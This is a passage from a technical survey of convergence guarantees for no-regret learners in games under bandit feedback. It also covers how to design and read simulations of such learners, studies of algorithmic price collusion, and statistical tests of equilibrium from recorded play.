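More exploration makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The two are equal when a = p/(2 + p), and both are then t^(−1/(2+p)), which matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. Around round 10,000, the scheme looks like this for three choices of p:

| Moment p | Chance of exploring | Exploring rounds so far | Gap when exploiting, ignoring constants |
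|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16% | 1,980 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4.6% | 700 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1% | 200 | 0.07 |

The players have to explore in the same rounds, so before round 1 they share a single random number between 0 and 1. They add this number to the running total of the exploration probabilities and explore whenever the sum passes a whole number. Fiegel and colleagues concede that sharing a number means the players are not uncoupled in the usual sense. The players still have to compute averages, and they learn nothing from the exploiting rounds.

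### One round, any given round, all rounds

A guarantee for a single round that everyone knows in advance is easy to get. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that the players can use any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds and play their average strategies in round T. A guarantee that covers only the final round therefore puts little constraint on the strategies in earlier rounds. Fiegel and colleagues' second method, which rewards mixing and does not need to compute averages, has this limitation because the players must tune it to T.

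Two stronger guarantees differ only in where "every t" stands:

- P(Gₜ ≤ bₜ) ≥ 1 − δ for every t. In any given round, the gap is small with probability 1 − δ.
- P(Gₜ ≤ bₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is small in all rounds of the run.

Explore-or-exploit easily meets the guarantee for a given round. If the players explore with constant probability δ/2, they have explored about δt/2 times by round t, and the gap in an exploiting round is of order √(2/(δt)). A given round is an exploring round with probability δ/2, and Exp3-IX fails with probability at most δ/2, so the gap is that small with probability at least 1 − δ. The rate is therefore t^(−1/2), the same as for average strategies. For δ = 0.05, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 4,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

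But the players keep exploring in one round out of forty forever, and the scheme guarantees nothing about their strategies in those rounds. Letting the exploration probability fall over time does not solve this. With a = 1/3, the players exploit with probability 95 per cent in round 10,000, yet every run contains about 260 exploring rounds between rounds 5,000 and 10,000. Exploration stops only if the probabilities have a finite sum, but then the players stop learning too.

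*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tension for a single learner. Low regret requires a good strategy in most rounds, while last-iterate convergence requires one in every round. Standard bandit algorithms that take the action with the highest plausible payoff don't meet the second requirement, because they occasionally return to poor actions.

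Under an all-rounds guarantee, the players can therefore explore only through small deviations. In the game with the unknown θ, a gap of at most t^(−r) in every round keeps |dₜ| to order t^(−r), so the sum of dₜ² over T rounds is at most of order T^(1−2r). Player 1 can then learn θ only to within order T^(−(1−2r)/2), so r is at most 1/4. In 2025 it was still open whether any rule could reach t^(−1/4) in all rounds with high probability.

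### Reaching t^(−1/4) in all rounds

In June 2025, Cai, Luo and colleagues improved the all-rounds rate from t^(−1/8) to t^(−1/5). In their method, each player runs a learner that produces a new strategy at every step, but plays the average of all the learner's strategies so far. The guarantee for averages therefore applies to the strategies being played.

The learner needs its payoffs against the opponent's latest hidden strategy, which the opponent never plays. It can recover these payoffs from two successive averages, and the recovery is exact if the feedback is exact. For example, if the opponent's average chance of heads in matching pennies is 0.50 after four hidden strategies and 0.54 after five, the fifth must have been 5 × 0.54 − 4 × 0.50 = 0.70.

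Under bandit feedback the players have to estimate their payoffs, and the subtraction magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 in the fifth average becomes 0.05 in the recovered value. To measure the payoffs of the t-th average accurately, the players hold it fixed in stage t for order t⁴ rounds, apart from a 1/t share of uniform exploration. After t stages the gap is of order 1/t and the players have used order t⁵ rounds, so the gap after k rounds is of order k^(−1/5).

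In February 2026, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues obtained a t^(−1/4) rate with high probability by a similar method in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*. Their players observe the payoff of their mixed strategies instead of the payoff of the drawn actions, so the result is not directly comparable. Maiti and colleagues also warn about a weaker kind of convergence in expectation, in which only the average of the strategies over runs approaches equilibrium. Example A satisfies that condition from the first round, even though the gap in each run is 1.

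In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) then achieved a rate of t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, in all rounds with high probability. Their players see only their own payoffs, share no random numbers and do not know the horizon. The algorithm combines plain importance-weighted estimates with the log barrier, a penalty that Pogodin and Lattimore had suspected was more stable than Exp3's entropy penalty.

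The log barrier keeps large estimates from causing large changes in strategy. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and a player loses with an action whose probability is 1/1,000, so the estimated loss is 1,000. Exp3 multiplies the action's weight by exp(−10), or about 0.00005. The log barrier lowers the probability by only about 1 per cent, and would lower it by no more than that from any other starting probability.

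To cover all rounds at once, the proof follows a quantity Uₜ, roughly the squared distance of the current strategies from a solution of the game with the log-barrier penalty:

1. In each round Uₜ shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 1/t. It also gains a term of order t^(−3/2) and random noise that averages zero.
2. As a result, exp(√t · Uₜ)/t never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale.
3. Neu's proof for Exp3-IX applied Markov's inequality to a supermartingale at the end of the run. *Ville's inequality* covers the whole run: a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or less has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.
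4. With probability at least 1 − δ, Uₜ is therefore at most ln(t/δ)/√t in all rounds. The gap is of order √Uₜ, or t^(−1/4) up to logarithms.

A player's mixed-strategy regret is at most the sum of the gaps, so it is also at most of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. This bound is weaker than the √T bound for Exp3-IX.

Fiegel and colleagues extend the result to games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker, but each update has to go through the whole game tree. Zhang proved the same rate for Markov games in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (October 2026). The previous exponent, from Cai and colleagues in 2023, was slightly worse than −1/9.

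Markov games are harder because the value of an action depends on the value of the next state, which the players are still estimating. Changing these estimates often makes the payoffs shift while the players are learning from them, but changing them slowly delays the estimation. Zhang's players keep two sets of estimates. One averages in new observations quickly. The other, which determines the payoffs they learn from, changes in small steps and only after play has passed through every state. The result assumes that play gets from any state to any other in at most L rounds on average, whatever strategies the players use, and the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to L.

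### What the rates mean in rounds

The number of actions m can matter as much as the exponent of t. The 2026 paper by Fiegel and colleagues does not say how its bound depends on m, but Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, works out from the proof that it is of order m²t^(−1/4). Zhang's theorem for Markov games reduces m² to m, and it also covers ordinary matrix games, which are Markov games with a single state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a gap of 0.1 takes the following numbers of rounds:

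| Result | What the bound limits | Gap after t rounds | Rounds, ignoring m | Rounds with ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3-IX | Average strategies, high probability | √m · t^(−1/2) | 10² | 10³ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 | Mean gap | √m · t^(−1/3) | 10³ | 3 × 10⁴ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 | Root mean square gap | √m · t^(−1/4) | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | Mean gap | √m · t^(−1/6) | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
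| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | All rounds, high probability | √m · t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | All rounds, high probability | m^(1/5) · t^(−1/5) | 10⁵ | 10⁶ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | All rounds, high probability | m² · t^(−1/4) | 10⁴ | 10¹² |
| Zhang, 2026, with one state | All rounds, high probability | m · t^(−1/4) | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |

With ten actions, the t^(−1/5) bound of 2025 requires fewer rounds than Zhang's t^(−1/4) bound until the target gap falls below about 0.001.

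The constants in these guarantees are also large. For two players with ten actions each, the explicit bound for explore-or-exploit guarantees a mean gap of 0.1 only after about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ rounds. For the method tuned to a known horizon, the bound on the root mean square gap in the last round reaches 0.1 after about 1.4 billion rounds.

### When players see each other's actions

The slow rates come from not seeing the opponent's actions. Companies usually see their competitors' prices, and bidders in an auction may see the winning bid. In the game with the unknown θ, if player 1 sees player 2's actions, it can compare its losses against heads with its losses against tails. It can then estimate θ even if player 2 tosses a fair coin every round.

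Hait and colleagues show that players with this information can reach a rate of t^(−1/2) in all rounds with high probability, the same as for average strategies. A simpler approach gives only t^(−1/4). Suppose each player estimates the payoffs and plays the equilibrium of the estimated game, but takes a random action with probability λ. If equilibrium play avoids a pair of actions, the players see its payoff only when both explore, which happens on the order of λ²t times. The error in that payoff is then of order 1/(λ√t), while exploration adds λ to the gap. Setting λ to t^(−1/4) balances the two terms and leaves a gap of the same order.

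Avoiding poor actions altogether does not work either, because the players can confirm that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium only by playing the alternatives, some of which are bad. Hait and colleagues' players instead solve the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, which keeps some probability on every action but much less on the bad ones. They update their strategies only about log t times in t rounds.

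Their bound is of order m²/√t. In September 2026, Zhang improved it to √(m/t), which is the best possible order up to logarithms. For ten actions and a gap of 0.1, this reduces the number of rounds from 10⁶ to 10³, ignoring constants. The players work in phases. Each phase halves the gap and keeps it at most 5/4 of its starting level throughout. The phases have failure probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to δ, so the guarantee covers all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

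## Choosing the length and number of simulated runs

The guarantees so far cover the worst case, and some apply only after 10¹⁵ rounds. A researcher who wants to know how particular learning rules behave in a particular game will usually simulate them instead. The right length and number of runs depend on what the simulation is meant to show.

### Averages, typical runs and nearly every run

An auctioneer who holds thousands of auctions a day needs to know the average revenue. Someone who says that two learners usually reach equilibrium is making a claim about the typical run. A firm that will use a learning rule once, in one market, needs to know how often the rule goes badly wrong. Each claim needs a different summary of the runs:

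| Claim about | Compute in each run | Report over all runs | What 100 runs establish with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcomes | Payoff, revenue or welfare | Mean | The true mean, to within about 0.2 standard deviations |
| The typical run | Gap | Median | The true median lies between the 40th and 61st smallest gaps |
| Nearly every run | Whether the gap exceeds ε | Share of bad runs | At most 3 per cent of runs are bad, if none of the 100 was |

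A high-probability bound is a claim about nearly every run, so a simulation that tests one has to count bad runs.

### What to measure

The program should compute the gap of each run before taking a mean, median or share. If it averages each player's regret over runs first, good and bad runs can cancel out, as in Example B.

A simulation program has access to the players' probabilities, so it can compute either kind of regret. Use of realised regret suits claims about what the players did, while mixed-strategy regret is better for judging how well a rule has learned. Claims about the players' current strategies require the exploitability gap in each round.

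Players can have small regret and still behave differently from the equilibrium under study. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) applies two tests to simulated bidders who decide whether to stay in an auction. The first is whether any bidder could gain more than a small amount by changing its behaviour. The second is whether each bidder's probability of staying is within 0.05 of a reference solution, for every observation that can occur under that solution. All 150 sets of learned strategies passed the first test, but only 141 passed the second. The first test weights each situation by how often it arises, so a large error in a rare situation hardly affects the result.

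### Longer runs and more runs

More runs give a better estimate of the mean and of the share of bad runs, but they do not bring any run closer to equilibrium. Longer runs can do that. Suppose that two players of matching pennies toss fair coins in every round. The table compares three simulations of player 1's realised regret per round. The last two use the same amount of computing, 10 million rounds:

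| Rounds per run | Runs | Mean regret per round | Standard error of the mean | Level that 5 per cent of runs exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0126 | 0.0018 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0126 | 0.0002 | 0.044 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

Making 100 times as many runs makes the estimate of mean regret ten times as precise, but it doesn't change the typical regret or the regret in bad runs. Making each run 100 times as long divides both of these regrets by ten.

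Longer runs help only if the rule's regret per round shrinks. They would not fix the problem in Example B or on the loss sequences where Exp3 fails, though more runs would reveal it.

The rule's horizon formula gives a sensible starting length, for example 2,364 rounds for two Hedge players with ten actions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The researcher can then repeat the simulation with runs 4 and 16 times as long. If regret grows like √T, the gap halves each time. If the median gap halves but the largest gaps do not shrink, the rule probably has rare bad runs. Many rules set their learning rate according to T, so each horizon needs new runs with its own learning rate.

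### No bad run in k runs

If each run is bad with probability p, the chance that none of k independent runs is bad is (1 − p)ᵏ. This falls below 5 per cent when p exceeds about 3/k, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A researcher who sees no bad runs in k can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/k. Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not happened yet, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 patients.

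To claim that at most 1 per cent of runs are bad, a researcher needs about 300 runs without a bad one, and a claim of 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000. Ten clean runs are consistent with a failure probability of up to 26 per cent. Each bad run raises the number required:

| Bad runs seen | Upper limit on p | Runs needed to claim p ≤ 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/k | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/k | 473 |
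| 2 | 6.3/k | 628 |
| 3 | 7.8/k | 773 |

A simulation is likely to support the claim only if the rule is much better than the claim requires. The chance that 299 runs include no bad ones is only 22 per cent if 0.5 per cent of runs are bad, and 74 per cent if 0.1 per cent are.

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shopping platform and six sellers who learn to exploit the biases of an AI agent that buys for consumers, and reports both means and counts of runs. Each setting had 100 runs of 20,000 rounds, and the results cover the last 40 per cent of each run. When the platform and the sellers learned together, consumers were worse off in all 100 runs, so the effect would be absent in at most about 3 per cent of runs.

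In another test only the sellers learned, while the platform gave a fixed weight to their bids when it ranked products. With a weight of 0.5, consumers were 7.1 per cent better off on average, with a confidence interval from 6.2 to 8.0 per cent. That interval describes only the mean. Consumers were worse off in 10 of the 100 runs, so between about 5 and 18 per cent of such markets would harm them.

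### Declaring equilibrium from an averaged curve

Suppose that in every run of matching pennies, the two players' probabilities of playing heads move around a circle of radius 0.4, centred on the equilibrium of 1/2 each. Each run starts at a random point on the circle. Learners in zero-sum games often cycle around an equilibrium in roughly this way.

In matching pennies, the exploitability gap is the sum of the distances of the two players' chances of heads from 1/2. On this circle, the gap stays between 0.40 and 0.57 in every round of every run. But if a researcher averages player 1's chance of heads over 100 runs, the curve stays within about 0.06 of 1/2 and looks like equilibrium play.

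Computing the gap in each run and then averaging avoids this problem and gives 0.51 here. Strategies are better plotted for single runs. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shows how two pricing algorithms respond to each other's prices in one representative run, because no algorithm follows the average strategy across runs.

### Mistaking sampling noise for a failure to converge

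The opposite mistake is to conclude that players have not converged because the gap of the actions they drew is still above ε. Even if two players of matching pennies toss fair coins from the first round, chance alone gives the empirical distribution of play about the following gaps:

| Rounds | Average gap | Gap that 5 per cent of runs exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.050 |
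| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

A researcher who runs these players for 1,000 rounds and requires a gap of at most 0.02 would reject nearly two runs in three, although the players were in equilibrium throughout. Adding more runs would give a more precise estimate of the rejection rate, but would not correct the mistaken conclusion that the players were out of equilibrium.

Mixed-strategy regret is 0 in all of these runs, so computing it answers the question. If only the actions are observable, for example because the players are commercial software, the researcher can simulate equilibrium players for the same number of rounds and check whether the observed gaps are larger than the simulated ones.

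### Ranking rules by their mean regret

Suppose rule A has a regret of 100 in every run, while rule B has 80 in 99 per cent of runs and 5,000 in the rest. Rule B's mean regret is about 129, so rule A is better on average and much safer.

In a simulation of 50 runs, rule B has a 61 per cent chance of having no bad run, in which case its mean is 80 and it ranks first. With 500 runs, it still ranks first 12 per cent of the time, because it does so whenever it has at most two bad runs. Neu's comparison of bandit rules used 50 runs per setting and had the same limitation. The standard deviation does not reveal the problem, because it is 0 for both rules in any simulation without a bad run.

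Outliers can also dominate the mean when they do appear. Frick tested how much each pricing algorithm could gain at the end of training by cutting its price for one period. The median gain was 0.0029 per cent and the 75th percentile was 0.017 per cent, but the mean was 0.06 per cent, about 20 times the median. Frick calls the mean a very unreliable statistic in this case.

Rules are easier to compare when they are run on the same random events. A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a *seed*, so each pair of runs can use one seed for both rules. If both rules' results have standard deviation σ, and their results on the same seed have correlation ρ, the difference in means over k seeds has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/k. With a correlation of 0.6, paired runs therefore need only 40 per cent as many seeds as independent runs for the same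 precision. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that simulations of learning agents often have such a correlation but that researchers do not routinely use it. Pairing makes the comparison of means more precise, but it does not make rare bad runs easier to find.

Another useful check is to count the seeds on which a ranking holds. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), language models set prices in auctions against automated sellers, and they fell into the same four tiers on each of ten seeds. With only ten runs, the tiers could still differ on up to 26 per cent of seeds.

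### Stopping when the curve first dips below ε

A researcher may watch regret per round during a run and stop as soon as it falls below ε. Suppose that a simulated opponent shows heads with probability 0.53 in every round, while player 1 is stuck on tails and learns nothing. Always showing heads would earn player 1 an average of 0.06 more per round, so its regret per round settles at 0.06. With ε = 0.05, the chance that the curve dips below ε at some point is nevertheless large:

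| Researcher starts watching after round | Chance of a dip below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100 | over 90 per cent |
| 1,000 | 75 per cent |
| 10,000 | 32 per cent |

If the researcher starts watching at round t of a long run, the chance that regret per round dips below ε = 0.05 at some point is about 2Φ(−0.01√t), where 0.01 is the distance between 0.06 and ε. Regret up to the dip is below 0.05 per round only because the opponent happened to show more tails than usual. If the run continued, regret would return to 0.06 per round.

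An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has its stated confidence only at a single round chosen in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) warns against computing such intervals after every observation and using the data to decide when to draw a conclusion. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a researcher who checks forever will eventually find an interval that misses the true value, however small each interval's failure probability.

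A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each round, that all contain the true value together with probability at least 95 per cent. The researcher can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give this formula for observations between −1 and 1 (and for others that vary no more widely):

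average so far ± 1.7 √( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t ),

where α is the failure probability for all rounds together. The formula depends on t in almost the same way as an ordinary interval does, since ln ln(2t) grows extremely slowly. It is 2.0 after 1,000 rounds and 2.7 after a million. The proof uses supermartingales, as did the all-rounds guarantees for current strategies.

In the example, the observation in each round is what heads would have earned minus what player 1 earned. After 10,000 rounds, the formula gives an interval of ±0.042, compared with ±0.020 for an ordinary interval. This formula is simple, but Howard and colleagues give tighter ones, whose intervals are less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a very wide range of sample sizes.

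A safe rule is to stop when the upper end of the interval falls below ε. In the example, the chance of ever stopping by mistake is then at most 5 per cent. If the true regret per round were 0.02, the rule would stop after about 20,000 rounds. An ordinary interval, computed at a round fixed in advance, would need about 4,300, so being able to stop at any time takes several times as many rounds.

The observations need not be independent or have a constant mean, so in a game with learning players the same formula covers a player's average expected loss from not always taking one particular action. If the player has m actions, the researcher computes an interval for each with failure probability α/m, and the largest upper end bounds the player's mixed-strategy regret per round.

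A few planned checks widen the confidence intervals less than continuous monitoring does. If the researcher checks only after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds, three ordinary intervals with a failure probability of α/3 each are enough, and each is only 22 per cent wider than a single interval with failure probability α.

The same mistake can affect the number of runs. Suppose a researcher plans 299 runs, extends the simulation to 473 after finding a bad run, and extends it again to 628 after finding a second. All three numbers come from the table for the claim that fewer than 1 per cent of runs are bad. If exactly 1 per cent are bad, the chance that one of the three checks supports the claim is 9 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The researcher should therefore fix the number of runs in advance or use a confidence sequence for the share of bad runs.

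### A surplus smaller than the noise

The bandit experiments in *No Coin Left Behind* illustrate the choice between more runs, longer runs and a better measure. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis ask how much more than the value of a zero-sum game a player can earn against a learner when the player knows the learner's rule. The learner uses Hedge or a related rule. In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the informed player plays rock with probability 5/9 in one round and 1/9 in the next, and splits the remaining probability evenly between paper and scissors. These two strategies average to the equilibrium. After each round the learner moves towards the best reply to the strategy it just faced, and the informed player switches to the other strategy, which does well against that reply.

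With exact feedback, this experiment has no randomness, so Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis needed only one run for each setting. The informed player's surplus grew steadily. Against Hedge with a small learning rate η, the surplus is about η/27 per round.

With bandit feedback, they made 500 runs of 5,000 rounds for each combination of game, rule and learning rate. They recorded the informed player's payoffs from the drawn actions and reported the median with the 10th and 90th percentiles. In rock-paper-scissors, the median surplus stayed close to zero at every learning rate, and the percentile bands were wide. They suggest much longer runs to test whether the surplus persists on average but is hidden by noise, or disappears because the learner's noisy estimates are correct on average.

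If both players choose all three actions about equally often, the payoff in each round has a variance of about 2/3, so the total over 5,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 58. With a learning rate of 1/√T, which is 0.014 here, the surplus would be only 2.6 if it carried over unchanged from exact feedback. The standard error of the mean over 500 runs is also 2.6, and the median is even less precise. The experiment would need about 3,800 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a mean clearly above zero.

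At this learning rate, the surplus is about √T/27 and the standard deviation about 0.8√T, so their ratio is the same at every horizon and longer runs would not help. They would help if the learning rate fell more slowly than 1/√T, because the surplus would then grow faster than the standard deviation.

The most effective change would be to compute the surplus from the two players' probabilities instead of the actions drawn. This removes the randomness of the draws, which causes nearly all of the noise, and the program already has the probabilities.

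The experiments therefore support the claim that the informed player usually earns about the value of the game against a bandit learner in rock-paper-scissors. They do not settle whether it earns more on average. The surplus was larger in the two other games, where the learner also had actions that were never best replies and took time to abandon them. In those games, the median surplus over 500 runs was clearly positive.

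### Pricing algorithms

Economists use simulations to test whether pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without an agreement between firms. Most of these simulations use *Q-learning*, a rule that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price in each situation and updates one entry per period. No theorem guarantees that several Q-learners in the same market will converge.

Later studies followed the design that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used in 2020, in which two simulated sellers each chose among 15 prices based on the last prices charged. They made 1,000 runs for each setting. A run ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically happened after around a million periods. For each run they measured the *profit gain*, which is 0 at competitive prices and 1 if the sellers earn as much as a monopoly.

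Across 1,000 runs in one closely examined setting, the mean profit gain was 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.11 and a margin of error for the mean of less than 0.01. Both sellers were playing a best response to each other in about half of the runs, with a margin of error of three percentage points. So 1,000 runs are enough to support claims about averages, typical runs and the share of runs in equilibrium, provided that the stopping rule is sound.

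The stopping rule tests for stability, so it can end a run before a slow change has begun. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) uses the same rule for sellers whose demand varies, and its runs took 2.3 million periods on average. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) studies sellers who do not remember past prices. High prices can last a long time in this market, but with enough exploration they disappear with probability one in the long run. Whether a study finds collusion there therefore depends on how long its runs are.

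Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, replaced Q-learning with two no-regret rules, Hedge and a perturbed version of follow-the-leader. In million-period runs on the same type of market, prices reliably fell to the competitive level. It was natural to guess that any no-regret rule would have the same effect.

Nisan and Zerah proved this guess false by constructing a coarse correlated equilibrium with arbitrarily high prices. The sellers always charge the same price, usually a high one and occasionally a far higher one. Suppose costs are zero, every customer buys from one of the two sellers, and the competitive price is 2, at which each seller earns 1 per round. If both sellers charge 4 in 96 per cent of rounds and 100 in the others, each earns about 3.85 per round. A seller who committed to a fixed price could earn at most about 3.63, because it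 would either miss the profit from the rare rounds at 100 or lose nearly all its customers in the other rounds. Some no-regret rules would therefore go on playing this way.

More or longer runs would not have revealed this, because the simulations covered only two rules and the guess was about all of them. Nisan and Zerah proved that prices do become competitive for a narrower class of rules, which almost never take an action that has nearly always been worse than some other action. This class includes Hedge and every rule with vanishing swap regret.

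Frick used a faster learner, *soft actor-critic*, in the market of Calvano and colleagues. It represents strategies and values with neural networks, so each observation also changes its estimates for similar prices. Frick made 100 runs of 50,000 periods each and studied prices over the last 5,000. Fixing the length avoids stopping a run too early because prices happen to be steady. A run of 50,000 periods is also closer to a realistic time span, since 50,000 hourly prices cover about six years and a million cover more than a century.

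The mean profit gain was about 0.3, and individual runs ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. To see whether the high prices were stable, Frick made one algorithm undercut the other for a single period and measured its average gain over the next 100 periods. Averaging over 100 periods makes the gains look very small. If an algorithm gains 20 per cent in the period when it deviates and nothing changes afterwards, its average gain is 0.2 per cent.

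Frick tested both algorithms in each of 100 runs, giving 200 tests. The deviation was not profitable in 36 per cent of the tests, with a confidence interval from 30 to 43 per cent. This interval treats the 200 tests as independent, although the two algorithms in a run learned from each other. If they always had the same result, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the interval would be about 27 to 45 per cent. Resampling whole runs instead of single tests to compute the interval would account for this dependence.

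Frick's abstract describes the result as 36 per cent of simulations in which high prices are mutual best responses. That requires the deviation to be unprofitable for both algorithms in the same run. The share of such runs can be at most 36 per cent, and would be only about 13 per cent if the two algorithms' results were independent. The share of runs in which neither algorithm gains by deviating corresponds to equilibrium, and a program can count it directly.

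## Judging regret and equilibrium from recorded actions

An economist studying a market, or a regulator investigating one, usually has a single record of the players' actions and can't rerun the play or see the players' mixed strategies. If the payoffs are known, the gap of the record can still be computed exactly, because it equals the largest realised regret divided by T, but the strategies behind the record can only be inferred statistically.

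### Independent draws from an equilibrium

Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, studied the simplest case, where the players follow the same equilibrium in every round and each round is an independent draw from it. They asked how many rounds it takes before the empirical distribution of the recorded actions is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ.

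In a Nash equilibrium the players draw independently of each other, so the observer records how often each player took each of its actions and multiplies these frequencies together. The product is an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability above 1 − δ once the number of rounds exceeds

8 ln(8mn/(δε)) / ε².

For two players with ten actions each, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 35,400 rounds. For the other two kinds of equilibrium, the observer uses the frequencies of joint actions:

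| Equilibrium | Bound on the number of rounds | Ten actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated | 2 ln(mn/δ) / ε² | 4,800 | 8,500 |
| Nash | 8 ln(8mn/(δε)) / ε² | 35,400 | 50,100 |
| Correlated | 2 (m ln m + ln(n/δ)) / ε² | 21,400 | 5.5 million |

The bounds are conservative. When two players choose their moves in matching pennies by tossing fair coins, the first formula gives about 3,500 rounds, but about 1,000 are enough.

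For a CCE, we must use the record to rule out a gain from any of mn commitments, m for each player, and this number enters the union bound as ln(mn). For a correlated equilibrium, each player has mᵐ ways to replace its actions with others, and the logarithm of that number is m ln m.

The Nash bound grows only logarithmically with the number of players because the proof combines the players' actions from different rounds, such as player 1's from round 3 and player 2's from round 8. If the strategies never change, this combined joint action has the same distribution as one actually played. Shifting the players' records against each other gives many samples of joint actions, and the product of the players' action frequencies is the average over all the shifts.

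The large number for correlated equilibrium is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose two players of matching pennies also call out a number from 1 to 1,000 in each round. A referee picks the number at random and gives it to both players, and it has no effect on payoffs. Each player now has 2,000 actions. After 1,000 rounds, about 368 of the numbers have come up exactly once. For each of these, the player who lost that round would have won by switching sides whenever they called that number. Each player loses about half of these rounds, so each has a swap regret of at least about 0.18 per round, even though both chose sides by tossing fair coins.

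Babichenko and colleagues also prove that every test for correlated equilibrium needs at least √(m/2) rounds, even if it only has to detect a gap above 1/2 and may be wrong a quarter of the time. Until a number comes up twice, an observer cannot tell whether the coin flips are fair or each number has a fixed outcome.

### A test with two kinds of error

To test whether the players' distribution has a gap of at most g, the observer computes the gap of the record and answers yes if it is at most g + ε/2. Two errors are possible:

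- The answer is no, although the players' distribution has a gap of at most g.
- The answer is yes, although the gap is above g + ε.

If the gap lies between g and g + ε, either answer counts as correct, because no finite record can distinguish a gap of exactly g from one slightly larger. Babichenko and colleagues show that both errors have probability at most δ after 8 ln(mn/δ)/ε² rounds for a CCE, four times as many as in the table. With two players, ten actions each, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 19,200 rounds, compared with about 353,000 for their Nash equilibrium test.

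In the CCE test, wrongly accepting a distribution is much rarer than wrongly rejecting one, because a single action whose gain shows up in the record is enough to reject correctly, while a false gain for any of the mn actions leads to a wrong rejection. At 19,200 rounds, the chance of accepting a distribution with a gap above g + ε is therefore at most δ/(mn), or 0.25 per cent.

### When the players are learning

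Each player's probabilities depend on earlier rounds, so learners' actions are not independent draws. The CCE test still works if the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality replaces the inequality for independent draws, as it did for Hedge, and this gives the same 19,200 rounds. The same substitution works for the correlated equilibrium test.

When the players are learners, however, the verdict applies to the averaged product distribution of one run, which they may never play again, whereas with independent draws it applies to a distribution that they will presumably keep using.

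The Nash test does not work when strategies change between rounds, because scrambling the rounds is valid only if the strategies stay the same. In Example B, where player 1 alternates sides and player 2 always matches or always mismatches, both players show heads half the time. The product of their frequencies is the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, so the Nash test accepts every run. The CCE test rejects them, because one player loses every round and the gap is 1/2.

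An observer with records of many separate pairs could get independent samples by taking one round from each pair. But this would test the run-averaged distribution, so the players in Example A, who toss one coin for the whole run, would pass.

### Auditing a seller's prices

US courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they treat high prices as illegal collusion, so pricing algorithms that reach high prices without communicating fall outside the law. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that a regulator could apply to a seller's own data, without seeing its source code. A seller counts as competitive if its swap regret per round goes to zero. Any seller can meet this standard, whatever the other sellers do, by using a suitable learning rule.

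They choose swap regret because ordinary regret lets some collusion through. In their example, a buyer's values for two sellers' goods are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both goods at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns 0.178 per round, more than the 0.177 it could get from the best single price, so its ordinary regret is negative. But it would have earned 0.191 by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its swap regret is positive.

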